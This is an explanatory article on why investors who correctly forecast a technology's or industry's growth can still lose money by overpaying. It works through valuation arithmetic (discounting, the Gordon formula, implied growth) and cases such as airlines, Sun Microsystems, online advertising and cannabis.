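# Overpaying for correct forecasts: how investors lose money when their prediction comes true

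## Being right about the future and being right about the price

Anyone who buys a company's shares relies on a forecast, for example that people will fly more often or shop online. But the share price may already reflect that forecast, so an investor can be right about the future and still lose money. This happened to many buyers of airline shares and to buyers in the internet boom of the late 1990s, the best-known case. Economists, fund managers and psychologists have asked how often this happens and why.

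In spring, a hypothetical maker of electric bicycles earns $2 a year per share, and a share costs $30. Ana expects sales of electric bicycles to triple within ten years, so she buys shares. By autumn electric bicycles are a popular topic, and the share price has risen to $120. Ben makes the same forecast as Ana, for the same reasons, and buys too. Ten years later, sales have tripled, yearly profit per share has tripled to $6, and the share trades at $90. Ana has tripled her money, a gain of 11.6% a year, while Ben has lost a quarter of his.

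A share is a part-ownership of a company. The US government's investor guide *Stocks* explains that its owner can gain if the price rises or if the company pays out some of its earnings as a dividend. The return is the change in price plus any dividends, as a percentage of the price paid. To keep the sums simple, the bicycle company pays no dividends. Profit per share is the company's yearly profit divided by the number of its shares, and the earnings multiple is the share price divided by profit per share. Ana paid 15 times earnings and Ben paid 60, and by the end the multiple was back at 15. The entry *price earnings ratio (P/E ratio)* in Moneysmart, the Australian government's money guide, describes the multiple as a way to see whether a share is expensive or cheap compared with its competitors. It is a rough gauge, because a company whose profits are about to grow severalfold deserves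 a higher multiple than one whose profits are flat.

Money due in ten years is worth less than money today, because money today can earn interest and the later payment may never come. The discount rate is the yearly return that investors require for the delay and the risk. Present value is the sum that would grow into the future payment at that rate. If investors in bicycle companies require 8% a year, $90 in ten years has a present value of about $42. Ana paid less than that, and Ben paid nearly three times as much.

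By autumn the tripling of sales was priced in, meaning the share price already reflected it, so Ben gained nothing extra when it happened. The price reflected much more than that, too. For Ben to earn 8% a year, the share had to reach about $259. At 15 times earnings, that required a profit of $17 a share, more than eight times the starting figure, whereas Ben had forecast only a tripling.

Real prices can depend just as heavily on the distant future. In *High Expectations Can Bring Big Risks*, the finance professor Cornell reports a calculation by the consulting firm CRA that splits a company's market value into two parts. The first is the value of current operations, meaning the profits analysts expect over the next five years plus all later profits, if they grow only as fast as the economy. The rest is what investors pay for projects further off, many of which nobody has thought of yet.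 In September 2018, current operations made up about 30% of market value at Amazon and Netflix, and 15% at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Boeing's value in the late 1990s came almost entirely from current operations.

### From a forecast to a return

A correct forecast that people will want a product does not establish that a company's shares will be a good investment. Demand has to turn into sales for the industry, and some of those sales have to go to the company whose shares the investor holds. The company has to keep part of its sales as profit, and that profit has to reach each share soon enough. The investor also has to have bought the shares at a price low enough to earn a decent return.

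Most of the links between a correct forecast and a good return have failed at some point. An industry can ship far more and take in little more if competition drives prices down. In the Capital Gains newsletter essay *Investors are Always Miss-Excited at the Peak*, Byrne Hobart imagines showing investors at past market peaks the economy of twenty years later. He thinks they would be delighted, as long as they looked at the tonnage of freight and not at what carriers charged for it. Investors also have to pick the right company. Someone who saw early that friendships would move online might have backed MySpace or Google+, but Meta won. Even when a company's sales grow, its profits may not. Investors who bought the big industrial trusts in 1901 saw production soar, but their companies went from growth businesses to low-margin suppliers of other growing businesses.

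The later links are easier to overlook. If the bicycle company pays for new factories by doubling the number of its shares, total profit has to rise sixfold for profit per share to triple. This shrinking of each share's claim is called dilution. Timing matters as much. If sales triple after twenty years instead of ten, Ana still triples her money, but she earns only 5.6% a year, less than the 8% she could fairly have asked for the risk. Hobart's best example of the last link is the investor who bought in 1929. That investor was right about radio and about electricity reaching most homes and factories, but the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell from about 380 in 1929 to an average of half that in 1949.

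### Three causes of a loss

An investor who buys a share because of a forecast may lose money through a forecast error, a valuation error or bad luck. A forecast error means the prediction was wrong, as when an investor expects electric bicycles to catch on and they never do. A valuation error means the investor paid more than the information available at the time could justify, whatever happened afterwards. Bad luck means the price was fair given what anyone could know at the time, but later events reduced the share's value.

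Ben's forecast of bicycle sales was right, but his loss doesn't prove that he overpaid. Suppose that in the autumn a court was about to decide a patent dispute, and the company had one chance in three of winning it and taking most of the market. Had it won, profit per share would have reached $40 and the share price $600. If it lost, the share price would be the $90 that Ben actually got. One third of $600 plus two thirds of $90 is $260, and the present value of $260 in ten years, at 8%, is almost exactly $120. On those odds, Ben paid a fair price and lost a fair bet. If the true chance was one in ten, he overpaid badly. Because the sales figures, the final price and Ben's loss are the same in both cases, nobody can tell from them what the odds were that autumn, or whether he overpaid.

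Ben's kind of bet is common. In *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, Bessembinder (2026) followed 29,754 US shares from 1926 to 2025. The median share lost 6.9% over its whole time on the market, including dividends, and 59.1% of companies left their owners worse off than short-term government debt would have. Yet the average share gained more than 30,000%, because 1,082 companies, under 4% of the total, account for the entire $91 trillion by which shares beat government debt. When so few companies produce all the net gains over government debt, most single purchases disappoint even at fair prices, so a loss on one share in a growing industry is weak evidence of overpaying. A price that depends on distant growth isn't proof of a mistake either. About 70% of Amazon's 2018 value lay in growth more than five years away, and Amazon is one of the five largest creators of wealth in the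 record.

Luck can also affect every share at once. *Mr. Buffett on the stock market* (Buffett and Loomis, 1999), an article that the journalist Carol Loomis drew from talks by the investor Warren Buffett, compares the growth of the US economy with that of the Dow from the end of 1964 to the end of 1981. The economy's yearly output rose by 370%, inflation included, while the Dow went from 874.12 to 875.00. Investors who correctly forecast the economic growth and held the Dow earned almost nothing except dividends. Buffett's main explanation is the interest rate on long-term government bonds, which climbed from just over 4% to more than 15%. When safe bonds pay that much, investors demand higher returns from shares too, which lowers the present value of future profits. Few people in 1964 expected rates of 15%, so most of the poor result looks like bad luck, though the comparison alone cannot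 show that the prices of 1964 were fair.

These causes are hard to separate in hindsight because people judge a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave people accounts of medical decisions and money gambles, each with its outcome, and asked how good the thinking behind them had been. The raters understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had had, but they still rated the same decision as better thought out when it ended well. The first of these experiments had only 20 participants. A replication with 692 people, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), set its method in advance, compared separate groups, and found the same effect. Ben looks foolish for paying $120 a share, but an investor who paid the same price on the same day would look like a visionary if the share had reached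 $600.

Some economists have looked for a rule to settle such cases. Siegel (2003), in *What Is an Asset Price Bubble?*, argues that nobody can identify a bubble, a steep rise in prices followed by a collapse, while it is happening. It can only be judged later, by whether the cash that companies earn justifies the old prices. Siegel would call a price a bubble only if the return that followed was more than two standard deviations from what investors could have expected, which is far outside the usual range. By that rule, neither 1929 nor 1987 counts as a bubble. Share returns vary so widely that an investor could overpay by a great deal and still get a return within those limits.

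Pástor and Veronesi's model in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* shows how a boom and crash could happen without any valuation error. At first, nobody knows how productive a new technology will be. While the technology is small, that uncertainty matters little to the economy. As general adoption approaches, it becomes a risk that investors cannot diversify away, so they require a higher return and prices drop, even though the technology succeeds. The boom and bust are clear in hindsight but could not have been predicted. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, think this is an unlikely explanation of real bubbles. They find that, under the model's standard settings, a boom and bust appears only if the date of the adoption decision is fixed in advance, and they see no sign of the mechanism in the internet boom. Their findings weaken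 this explanation of how fairly priced stocks could boom and crash, but Ben's patent case does not depend on it, and bad luck remains a possible explanation for losses.

The useful test has three parts. Did the forecast come true? What had to happen to justify the price, judged by what people knew when they paid it? And did buyers who paid similar prices in many similar cases lose on average? The last question is the most useful for telling valuation error from bad luck. If Ben's odds were right, about a third of such purchases should return five times the money, and the group as a whole should do fine. If hundreds of buyers at 60 times earnings do poorly as a group, the odds implied by the price were wrong. The cases have to be separate, though, because a hundred internet shares that fall in the same year are closer to one bet than to a hundred.

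### Graham on airlines, Buffett on cars and aircraft

In *The Intelligent Investor* (1949), Benjamin Graham, the fund manager who taught Warren Buffett, described a buyer of airline shares who believes that their future is "even more brilliant than the trend the market already reflects". He wrote that such a reader would get more from the book's warnings than from any positive technique in it. A trend that the market already reflects is "priced in". Graham added the evidence in a revision he finished in the early 1970s. By then air traffic had grown spectacularly, and airline revenues had grown faster than those of the computer industry. Yet in 1970, a record year for traffic, the airlines lost about $200 million, and their shares had fallen further than the market.

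Graham's moral was that obvious prospects for growth do "not translate into obvious profits for investors". The airline case supports this, but the forecasting error there was about profits rather than traffic. The airlines ran into technical problems and bought too many planes, and Graham says the professional fund managers were wrong about the industry's near future. He gives no share prices, so his account doesn't show whether the buyers had also overpaid. Nor does he say that growth shares always lose. The funds made large gains on IBM, but held little of it because the price looked high and nobody could be sure how fast it would grow. Graham makes his point about price a few pages later: the worst losses were in shares whose buyers "forgot to ask 'How much?'" Jason Zweig connects the two points in his commentary in the 2003 edition, writing that foreseeing the fastest-growing industry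 has no real value if most other investors expect the same thing.

Buffett made the case again in 1999, near the top of the internet boom. At least 2,000 makes of car had existed in the United States, but by the 1990s three American car companies were left, "themselves no lollapaloozas for investors". Of about 300 aircraft makers active between 1919 and 1939, only a handful survived. As of 1992, the country's airlines had made a combined profit of zero since the beginning of aviation. Buffett and Loomis conclude that a firm's advantage over its competitors, and how long that advantage will last, matter much more to an investor than how far the industry will change society or how fast it will grow.

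Buffett's argument leaves room for carmakers that made their shareholders money. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?* (2018) puts General Motors among the twenty companies that created the most wealth for shareholders between 1926 and 2016. But it was hard to pick General Motors out of 2,000 carmakers beforehand. Bessembinder, in an interview quoted in Morrow's *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market* (2026), sees "a big distinction" between identifying such shares in hindsight and identifying them in advance. The list of failed car companies, like Graham's airline example, also omits purchase prices. It shows that most entrants failed, but not whether their first shareholders paid too much or paid a fair price for a small chance of a large gain.

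In the other half of the article, Buffett discusses the price of the whole market. In March 1999 investors valued the 500 largest US companies at about $10 trillion, about 30 times their yearly profit of $334 billion. Even investors with more than twenty years' experience expected shares to return 12.9% a year over the next decade. Buffett thought 6% was the most probable figure, with the economy growing at about 5%, and declined to say what the market would do next. He also said he believed wholeheartedly in the information revolution.

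## How a share price contains a forecast

Ben paid $120 for his bicycle share. At that price, he could reasonably hope to earn 8% a year only if profit per share could be expected to reach about $17. For any share, an investor can use the standard formula for a share's value to work back from the price to the profit it requires.

### The value of a stream of payments

The formula comes from John Burr Williams, a security analyst who enrolled as a doctoral student at Harvard to understand the crash of 1929. In *The Theory of Investment Value* (1938) he argued that a share is worth the present value of all the dividends it will ever pay. "Earnings are only a means to an end", he wrote, in a passage that the analysts' professional body CFA Institute (2012) quotes. He added a rhyme in which people keep a cow for her milk and a share for her dividends. In symbols:

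P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

P is the value of one share today. D₁ is the dividend it will pay in one year, D₂ the dividend in two years, and so on for as long as the company lasts. If the discount rate, r, is 8%, a dollar due in one year is worth 93 cents today, a dollar due in ten years 46 cents, and a dollar due in thirty years 10 cents.

The formula also works for companies that pay no dividends. An investor who plans to sell after ten years can replace every dividend after that date with the expected sale price, because the next owner will be paying for those later dividends.

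Nobody can forecast each dividend separately for ever, so analysts often use a shortcut named after the economist Myron Gordon. If dividends grow at the same rate g every year, each term in the sum is (1 + g)/(1 + r) times the term before it, and the endless sum shrinks to:

P = D₁/(r − g)

The shortcut works only if g is smaller than r. *Competitive Advantage Period* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026), a Morgan Stanley research report, gives the example of a company that can distribute $2 next year, with a discount rate of 7% and growth of 3%. The company is worth $2/0.04, or $50. With growth of 5%, it is worth $100.

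Turned round, the same equation gives the buyer's return:

r = D₁/P + g

The return is the dividend as a percentage of the price, plus the growth rate. The buyer of the $50 share gets 4% in dividends and 3% in growth. The buyer of the $100 share gets 2% and 5%. Both earn 7%, so the second buyer gains nothing from picking the faster-growing company. *Rational Numbers* (2021), by the fund manager Lindsell Train, makes the same point about markets in general. If traders move out of expensive shares and into cheap ones until all offer the same return, a higher price cancels the benefit of faster growth.

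### Solving for the forecast

An analyst usually forecasts a company's cash flows, discounts them and compares the result with the share price. Rappaport and Mauboussin (2001), in *Expectations Investing*, recommend starting from the price instead. The investor works out the future profits that would give buyers a normal return at today's price, called the implied expectations, and then asks whether the company is likely to do better or worse. According to the book's companion website, a share whose price fully reflects the company's future performance will not earn its buyers a superior return.

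Suppose a share costs $100, earns $1 and pays no dividend, and that in ten years it will trade at 20 times earnings. That is an ordinary multiple. In June 2026, the S&P 500 index of large US companies traded at 21.9 times expected 2026 earnings (Mauboussin and Callahan, *Opportunities and Expectations*, 2026).

To earn 8% a year, the buyer needs $100 × 1.08¹⁰, which is about $216. At 20 times earnings, a price of $216 takes a profit of about $10.80 a share. Profit per share therefore has to multiply by 10.8 in ten years, which means growing by about 27% a year. Slower growth gives these results:

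| Yearly growth in profit per share | Profit per share in year ten | Price at 20 times earnings | Buyer's yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $4.05 | $81 | −2.1% |
| 17.5% | $5.00 | $100 | 0% |
| 20% | $6.19 | $124 | 2.2% |
| 27% | $10.80 | $216 | 8% |

An investor who correctly forecast profit growth of 20% a year for a decade would earn about 2% a year. One who correctly forecast 15% would lose 19% of their money over the decade, even though profits quadrupled. Few companies keep up even 20% growth for long. In Mauboussin and Callahan's US data since 1950, just over 30% of companies whose sales had grown that fast for three years did so for another three.

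A delay also lowers the return. If profit reaches $10.80 in year 15 instead of year 10, the share still rises to $216, but the return falls from 8% to about 5% a year. To earn 8% a year over fifteen years, the buyer would need a price of $317, and so a profit of almost $16.

For real companies, Rappaport and Mauboussin take plausible figures for sales growth, profit margin and investment, and calculate how many years of such growth the share price requires. Expectations Investing's *Online Tutorial #8* does this for the pizza chain Domino's in September 2020. It assumes that sales grow 7% a year, that the company keeps 17.5% of sales as operating profit, and that investors require a 5.35% annual return. If the forecast period stops at the end of 2020, a share is worth $285. Each added year raises the value, which matches the actual price of $418 when the forecast period runs through 2027,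 its eighth year.

Mauboussin and Callahan worked out the forecast in Microsoft's share price on March 31, 2026, when a share cost about $370. They used analysts' forecasts for the next few years, then assumed that after-tax operating profit would grow 11% a year, a pace that only the top fifth of companies of comparable size reach. With a required return of 9.1%, the price implied 17 to 18 years of growth on this path. Microsoft's yearly sales would reach about $2.1 trillion by 2043, compared with $282 billion in 2025. If the growth phase had ended in 2026, the same model would have valued the share at $200. An investor can agree that Microsoft will keep growing and still doubt that it will keep up this pace until 2043.

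### Dividends, growth and the multiple

A share's return has three sources: the dividends it pays, the growth of profit per share, and the change in the earnings multiple. Without dividends the link is exact:

1 + return = (1 + growth in profit per share) × (1 + change in the multiple)

In the example, the multiple falls from 100 to 20 over ten years, a decline of 14.9% a year. Profit grows 20% a year, so the share price rises only about 2% a year (1.20 × 0.851 ≈ 1.02). Any dividends add to that return.

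Mauboussin and Callahan divide a share price into what the company's current profits would be worth if they stayed flat for ever, and a remainder that buyers pay for growth. At Microsoft, the remainder fell from 85% of the price in 1999 to minus 53% in 2012, when the shares cost less than the current profits alone would have justified. Sales and profits grew throughout, but the share price stayed roughly flat for about a decade after the dot-com crash. Amazon's remainder also fell, from above 100% in the late 1990s, when the company was losing money, to its lowest year-end level at the end of 2025. But Amazon's profits grew fast enough for its shares to rise a great deal.

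The growth in the equation is growth per share, which dilution reduces. Suppose total profit grows by 20% a year, as the investor predicted, but the company also issues 3% more shares every year. Profit per share then grows by only 16.5% a year. After ten years it is $4.61 instead of $6.19, and at 20 times earnings the share sells for $92. The investor would have earned 2% a year without the new shares, but now loses money despite being right about the company's profits.

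Williams's formula can take account of this if D covers everything that passes between the company and its owners. Israel, Laursen and Richardson (2020), in *Is (systematic) value investing dead?*, define D as dividends plus the money the company spends on buybacks, minus the money it raises by issuing shares. New shares don't always hurt existing holders, because a company that sells stock at 100 times earnings raises a lot of cash for each share and may invest it well.

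Shares given to employees as pay are easy to overlook because they cost the company no cash. Mauboussin and Callahan argue that an analyst can treat them as either an expense or dilution and get the same result. Most brokerage analysts do neither when they estimate the cash available to shareholders, and studies of their reports find that analysts who leave out this cost set higher and more optimistic price targets.

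### Growth shares and the coin game

The Gordon formula is very sensitive to the growth rate. With a dividend of $2 and a discount rate of 7%, raising growth from 3% to 4% lifts the value from $50 to about $67. At 5% it is $100, and at 6% it is $200. The formula divides the dividend by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, and each extra point of growth shrinks that gap.

In 1957 the finance scholar David Durand explained this sensitivity with the St. Petersburg paradox, a puzzle the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli had published in 1738. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, and so on, doubling each time. The chance of stopping at each toss halves as the prize doubles, so every possible length of game adds $1 to the average winnings, and because the length has no limit, the average is infinite. Yet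 people typically offer between $2 and $25 to play, according to *The St. Petersburg Paradox and Capital Asset Pricing* (Eisdorfer and Giaccotto, 2014).

Durand turned the game into a share by changing the coin and the prizes. The chance of heads on each toss becomes r/(1 + r), which is 7.4% when r is 8%. Each tails pays a dividend, which starts at D₁ and grows at rate g per toss, and the first heads ends the game. The average winnings are D₁/(r − g), which is the Gordon formula. The discount rate represents the chance that the payments stop. If the dividends grow at least as fast as the chance of receiving them shrinks, the value is infinite, and no sensible person would pay it.

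In this comparison, faster growth puts more of the share's value in distant dividends. Dividends after year twenty make up 47% of the $50 share at 3% growth and 69% of the $100 share at 5%. Durand, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Is valuing SaaS stocks a special form of the Petersburg Paradox?*, called growth shares "the ultimate in investments of long duration". He doubted that the usual formulas could value them reliably. Two months later Graham (1957) repeated Durand's conclusion that the problem "offers no great hope of a satisfactory solution".

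Mauboussin and Callahan recount that Graham called the formulas in Williams's book "unimpeachable" but objected to the inputs. In Williams's valuation of Phoenix Insurance, 95% of the total came from the value he assigned to the company after its growth ended, which he set at 20 times expected normal earnings.

Infinite values follow only from the assumption that fast growth lasts for ever. Eisdorfer and Giaccotto consider this assumption unrealistic because success attracts competitors, so they use a growth rate that drifts back to a long-run average. The value is then finite for any plausible company, however fast it is growing now, but it depends mostly on the long-run average and only slightly on today's growth rate. This solves Durand's mathematical problem but not his practical one, because investors know least about the long-run rate.

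An assumed growth rate can look implausible when carried far into the future. Klement, in *On the importance of long-term earnings forecasts*, calculated in 2019 that if Amazon's profits grew at the expected long-term rate of 37.6% a year, its market value would exceed the yearly output of the US economy by 2050. After technology shares fell in 2022, the expected rate was 3.5%. Share prices can move with such changes in long-term expectations. In the CRA calculations that Cornell reports, the part of Yahoo's share price that depended on growth more than five years away rose from almost nothing in 1997 to over $200 at the peak, then fell to about $10 at the end of 2001. That part accounted for almost all of the share's rise and fall. CRA found the same pattern at Cisco, which makes internet equipment, and at Sun Microsystems.

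### Sun Microsystems at ten times sales

Sun made servers, the computers that run websites and company networks. According to DQ India's *Sun A CEO's Last Stand*, its chief executive, Scott McNealy, refused in the mid-1990s to follow competitors in building servers for Microsoft's Windows, and the machines Sun built instead were faster and more reliable than its rivals'. Investors had good reason to admire Sun, and during the internet boom they paid $64 a share, which valued the company at ten times its yearly sales.

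In 2002 McNealy asked in *Business Week* what investors had been thinking when they paid that price. In his remarks, reprinted in Kailash Concepts' *Sun Microsystems Inc*, he said that to return their money in ten years, Sun would have had to pay out all its sales as dividends every year. It would have had to spend nothing on parts, its 39,000 employees, tax or research, while keeping sales steady for the whole decade. The shareholders would also have had to pay no tax on the dividends.

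McNealy's test is too strict because it leaves out growth and requires a share to pay for itself in ten years, when a good share can take longer. It is also too lenient because it ignores interest. Ten yearly payments of $6.40 add up to $64, but discounted at 8% they are worth only about $43.

The method from the earlier example gives a fairer test. At ten times sales, a $64 Sun share had $6.40 of yearly sales behind it. To return 8% a year for ten years, the share had to reach about $138. At 20 times earnings, that price required a yearly profit of $6.91 a share, more than Sun's entire sales per share at the time of purchase. If Sun kept 10% of its sales as profit, the buyer paid 100 times earnings, and sales per share had to grow by 27% a year, just as in the example. At that margin, growth of 15% a year for ten years would have left the buyer with a 19% loss. At a 20% margin, the required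 growth drops to about 18% a year.

Sun fell far short of all these figures. Its shares lost 80% of their value in the twelve months from October 2000, and the company then reported quarterly revenue 43% lower than a year before, according to Computerwoche's *Sun shines on silver anniversary*. Buyers at $64 had misjudged the company's sales, so much of their loss came from forecast error. By the same arithmetic, they would probably have lost money even with a much better forecast.

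The same exercise can include growth from the start. In 2020 MBI Deep Dives looked for assumptions under which an index of cloud software companies, then priced at 17.7 times yearly sales, would return about 10% a year. Combined sales had to grow from about $80 billion to about $1.5 trillion by 2037, while after-tax operating profit rose from 5% to 33% of sales. The analysis showed how optimistic the assumptions had to be and was not a prediction.

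### How far to trust the answer

The growth rate that comes out depends on the return the investor requires and the final multiple, and the investor chooses both. For the $100 share that earns $1, the required growth over ten years is:

| Final multiple | 6% return | 8% return | 10% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 28% | 31% | 33% |
| 20 | 25% | 27% | 29% |
| 30 | 20% | 22% | 24% |

The multiple affects the required growth more than the return does here. Doubling the multiple from 15 to 30 lowers the required growth by about nine percentage points, while raising the return from 6% to 10% adds between four and five. Even the most generous combination requires growth of 20% a year for a decade. The method gives a fairly firm answer at extreme prices whatever the inputs, but at ordinary prices a small change in either input can make a share that looked expensive look cheap.

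The final multiple is a forecast too. By the Gordon formula, if a share costs 20 times next year's earnings and returns 8% a year, and the company pays out 60% of its profits, those profits must grow by 5% a year forever. Mauboussin and Callahan calculate that a company with no valuable growth left would be worth only 12.5 times earnings at the same 8%. Using a final multiple of 20 therefore assumes that the company will still have plenty of valuable growth ahead after ten years of very fast growth.

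A price also does not show whether buyers expect high profits or are content with a low return. Israel and colleagues, who work for the investment firm AQR, consider it virtually impossible to separate the two with real data. A $100 price may mean that investors expect growth of 27% and want an 8% return, or that they expect growth of 20% and will accept a 2% return. In the second case, investors have not misjudged the company, and the low return will not surprise them.

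Implied growth is also an average over the possible outcomes, as in Ben's patent case. The $10.80 of profit could reflect a one-in-four chance of $43 and a three-in-four chance of nothing. An investor who compares implied growth with a single best guess about the company will therefore judge some fairly priced shares to be overpriced.

Finally, the people who set prices may not be discounting future profits. According to the finance professors Ben-David and Chinco, analysts who publish share price targets mostly ask how the market priced a company with similar earnings last year, and the earnings multiple over the previous twelve months accounts for 91% of the variation in those targets. If investors do the same, the price could have come from last year's multiple without anyone believing in growth of 27%. The buyer still needs that growth to earn 8%, but a high multiple can carry over from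 year to year without anyone checking how much growth it requires.

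## Why investors in a successful technology can still lose: the main explanations

Working back from a share price shows how much growth its buyers need, but not why they paid so much. Economists have suggested that investors may forget how many companies are chasing the same customers, overreact to good news, or disagree so widely that only the most optimistic end up owning the shares. In each case, the shares would be overvalued. Pástor and Veronesi argue that fair prices can also soar and collapse while a technology succeeds, in which case the investors who lost money were only unlucky.

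### Crowding

*Big Markets, Over Confidence and the Macro Delusion!* (Damodaran, 2015) explains how sensible people can overpay for every company in a market whose growth they have all foreseen. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, gives the example of an analyst he met in a television waiting room in October 2013. The analyst thought Twitter was worth at least $60 a share because the online advertising market was huge, but he had no figure for its size and knew only that it was "really big".

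An entrepreneur spots a large market and persuades venture capitalists, who finance young companies in return for shares, to back a product. Six other entrepreneurs spot the same market at about the same time and find their own backers. If all these entrepreneurs and investors were unbiased, they would take their rivals into account and value their companies lower, and a few would drop out. But overconfident people are more likely than others to start or finance companies, so each group overrates its own chances.

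Suppose seven companies with equal chances are competing for a market, and one will win all of it and be worth $7 billion. Each company is then worth $1 billion. If each company's investors put its chance at one in four, each company sells for $1.75 billion, and investors as a whole pay $12.25 billion for a prize of $7 billion. Nobody has misjudged the market. One in four isn't an absurd chance for a good company, and the winner's backers quadruple their money, so the mistake is visible only when the seven prices are added up.

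Cornell and Damodaran (2020), in *The Big Market Delusion*, turned this argument into a general account of booms, using online retail, online advertising and cannabis as cases. High valuations attract more companies, which cut prices to win customers and spend more to grow. The industry's sales may match the forecast while most companies fall short of their own forecasts. In his slides *The Macro Delusion*, Damodaran (2015) predicts more overpricing in larger markets, younger markets, and markets where one winner takes nearly everything.

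In August 2015 Damodaran took the listed companies with large online advertising sales and calculated the sales each would need in ten years to justify its price, so that he could add them up for the whole market. Investors valued Facebook's business at $246 billion. It had sales of $14.6 billion over the previous year and kept 32% of them as operating profit. At a required return of 9%, its sales had to grow by 24% a year, to $129 billion in 2025, to justify that price. Advertising made up 91% of Facebook's sales, so at the same proportion it needed $118 billion from advertisers.

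| Worldwide advertising | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| All advertising, 2014 | 545 |
| Online advertising, 2014 | 138 |
| Online sales that Facebook's price required for 2025 | 118 |
| Online sales that all the listed companies' prices required for 2025 | 523 |
| Damodaran's optimistic forecast of the online market in 2025 | 466 |

Facebook's price looked defensible on its own, since it required about a quarter of the market under the optimistic forecast. The companies' combined prices required 112% of that market. Damodaran's total excluded Snapchat, which was still private, and companies such as Apple that earned some advertising money on the side.

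It is hard to show that a single price was too high. Ben's $120 could reflect a one-in-three chance of winning a patent case, and nobody could refute those odds afterwards. Adding up the sales that investors expect from every company in a market avoids this problem, because rivals can't all win. Whatever the odds for each company, the total should match the sales that investors expect for the whole market. This check is still inexact, because a winner with few competitors may earn a higher profit margin and so need fewer sales to justify its price, and companies can find customers outside the market as the analyst defined it.

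The result of this calculation also depends on the inputs. When Damodaran (2013) first did it, share prices required $319 billion of online advertising in 2023. Raising the required return to 12% for every company increased that figure by more than 25%, to above $400 billion. The 12% gap in 2015 is smaller than that increase, although Damodaran thought his choices in both years erred on the low side.

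Damodaran repeated the exercise in *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion* (2019) and got $573 billion for 2029. That was only slightly more than his 2015 figure, which was for 2025, and he took this as a sign that investors had begun to allow for the size of the market.

The weakest input turned out to be Damodaran's forecast of the online advertising market. Google and Facebook's parent, Meta, reported about $425 billion of advertising revenue between them for 2024, close to his optimistic case for the whole world in 2025. Meta's total sales in 2024, about $165 billion, were already well above the $129 billion it needed in 2025 to justify its 2015 price. Damodaran, rather than the investors, had misjudged the market's growth. His reasoning about crowding can still be right, but the test depends on an accurate forecast of the market.

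The cannabis boom ended as Cornell and Damodaran would expect. In October 2018 the ten most valuable cannabis companies were worth over $48 billion, more than twenty times their combined sales. Cautious forecasters expected worldwide marijuana sales to triple to $70 billion by 2024. Within about a year the main cannabis fund lost over half its value, and Tilray, the most valuable of the companies, lost 81%. Damodaran saw no significant change in the business during that time and thought investors had realized that the big market would not bring the results they had hoped for. By his own account, though, investors had also cut their forecasts of growth and profit, so their losses came from forecast errors as well as overpaying. He and Cornell also chose famous booms as their cases, so the cases can't show how often a big market leads to overpricing.

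Shipping is a simpler case because owners buy a machine rather than a share of an uncertain business. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, Greenwood and Hanson (2015) studied dry bulk ships, which carry cargoes such as grain and coal. When demand for shipping rises, freight rates jump because new ships take time to build. Owners earn a lot and order more ships. In Greenwood and Hanson's model, owners expect the strong demand to last longer than it will, and they don't allow enough for the ships their competitors are ordering. The new ships then compete for the same cargo, and rates turn out lower than the buyers who paid most had expected. The data fit this account. High earnings coincided with high prices for used ships and heavy investment in new ones, and low returns followed.

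Overestimating how long high earnings will last and neglecting competitors could each cause low returns after a boom. *An analysis of irrational behaviour in container shipping*, a master's thesis, tested the two mistakes separately for container ships. Buyers valued ships as if high earnings would fade much more slowly than they did. But heavy investment did not reliably predict low returns, so the thesis rejected the idea that owners neglect their competitors. One insignificant result is weak evidence against that idea, though it suggests that neglect of competitors is the harder mistake to detect.

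Competition also determines who keeps the gains from a successful invention. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that between 1948 and 2001 American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. Investors who value companies by how useful their products will be could therefore pay far too much. The estimate doesn't show that investors do overpay, since they may already allow for this in their bids.

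### Overreaction

A company that reports several years of fast growth is more likely than others to become a giant. *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) argues that investors recognize this but overestimate the chance. It compares them with a doctor who sees a positive test for a rare disease. The test makes the disease more likely, and a sick patient comes readily to mind, so the doctor may put the chance far too high even though most people who test positive don't have the disease. In the same way, good news about a company makes investors think of "the next Google".

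In their model, the believed probability of an outcome depends on how much likelier the news has made it:

believed probability ∝ p × (p/p₀)^θ

Here p is the true probability after the news, p₀ is the probability without the news, and θ is the strength of the overreaction, with zero meaning that beliefs are accurate. The sign ∝ means that the results must be scaled to add up to one. Suppose a company had one chance in a thousand of becoming a giant, and strong earnings raise the true chance to one in a hundred. If θ is 1, investors put the chance at about 9%. They are right that it has risen, but their estimate is about nine times the true figure.

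If the possible growth rates follow a bell curve, a θ of 1 makes the forecast move exactly twice as far as the news justifies. Using stock analysts' forecasts of long-term earnings growth and the growth that followed, Bordalo and colleagues estimated that the forecasts did move about twice as far as they should have.

Investors who double the effect of good news in their forecasts can lose much of their return. Suppose a company earns $1 a share, pays no dividends and will trade at 20 times earnings in ten years. Good news raises its true growth prospects from 10% to 15% a year, but investors expect 20%. At a required return of 8%, they should pay about $37 a share, but they pay $57. If profits then grow by 15% a year, faster than anyone had expected before the news, the buyers earn 3.5% a year instead of 8%.

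Older theories of overreaction mostly assume that people extend a trend by a mechanical rule. Bordalo and colleagues make different, testable predictions. The companies that analysts like best should include more future giants than other companies do, but fewer than analysts believe. Forecasts for those companies should fall even without bad news, because analysts know that fast growth tends to fade. Overreaction should be stronger where earnings are volatile or changes in them last, since good news is then more informative about the future. They found all of this in American data from 1981 to 2016, and shares in the companies analysts liked best earned low returns, as the theory requires.

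Analysts also underreact to some news in the short run and overreact only in their forecasts for the next three to five years, so the model doesn't suggest that every piece of good news leads to overpaying. It also predicts equally large mistakes about disliked companies, but in the data those mistakes are smaller. And the forecasts come from analysts, who may not think like the people who buy the shares. *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this last doubt with an index of expected long-term growth for the S&P 500 companies. When the index was high, forecasts later proved too optimistic and the whole market earned low returns, so the analysts' errors seem to have affected prices.

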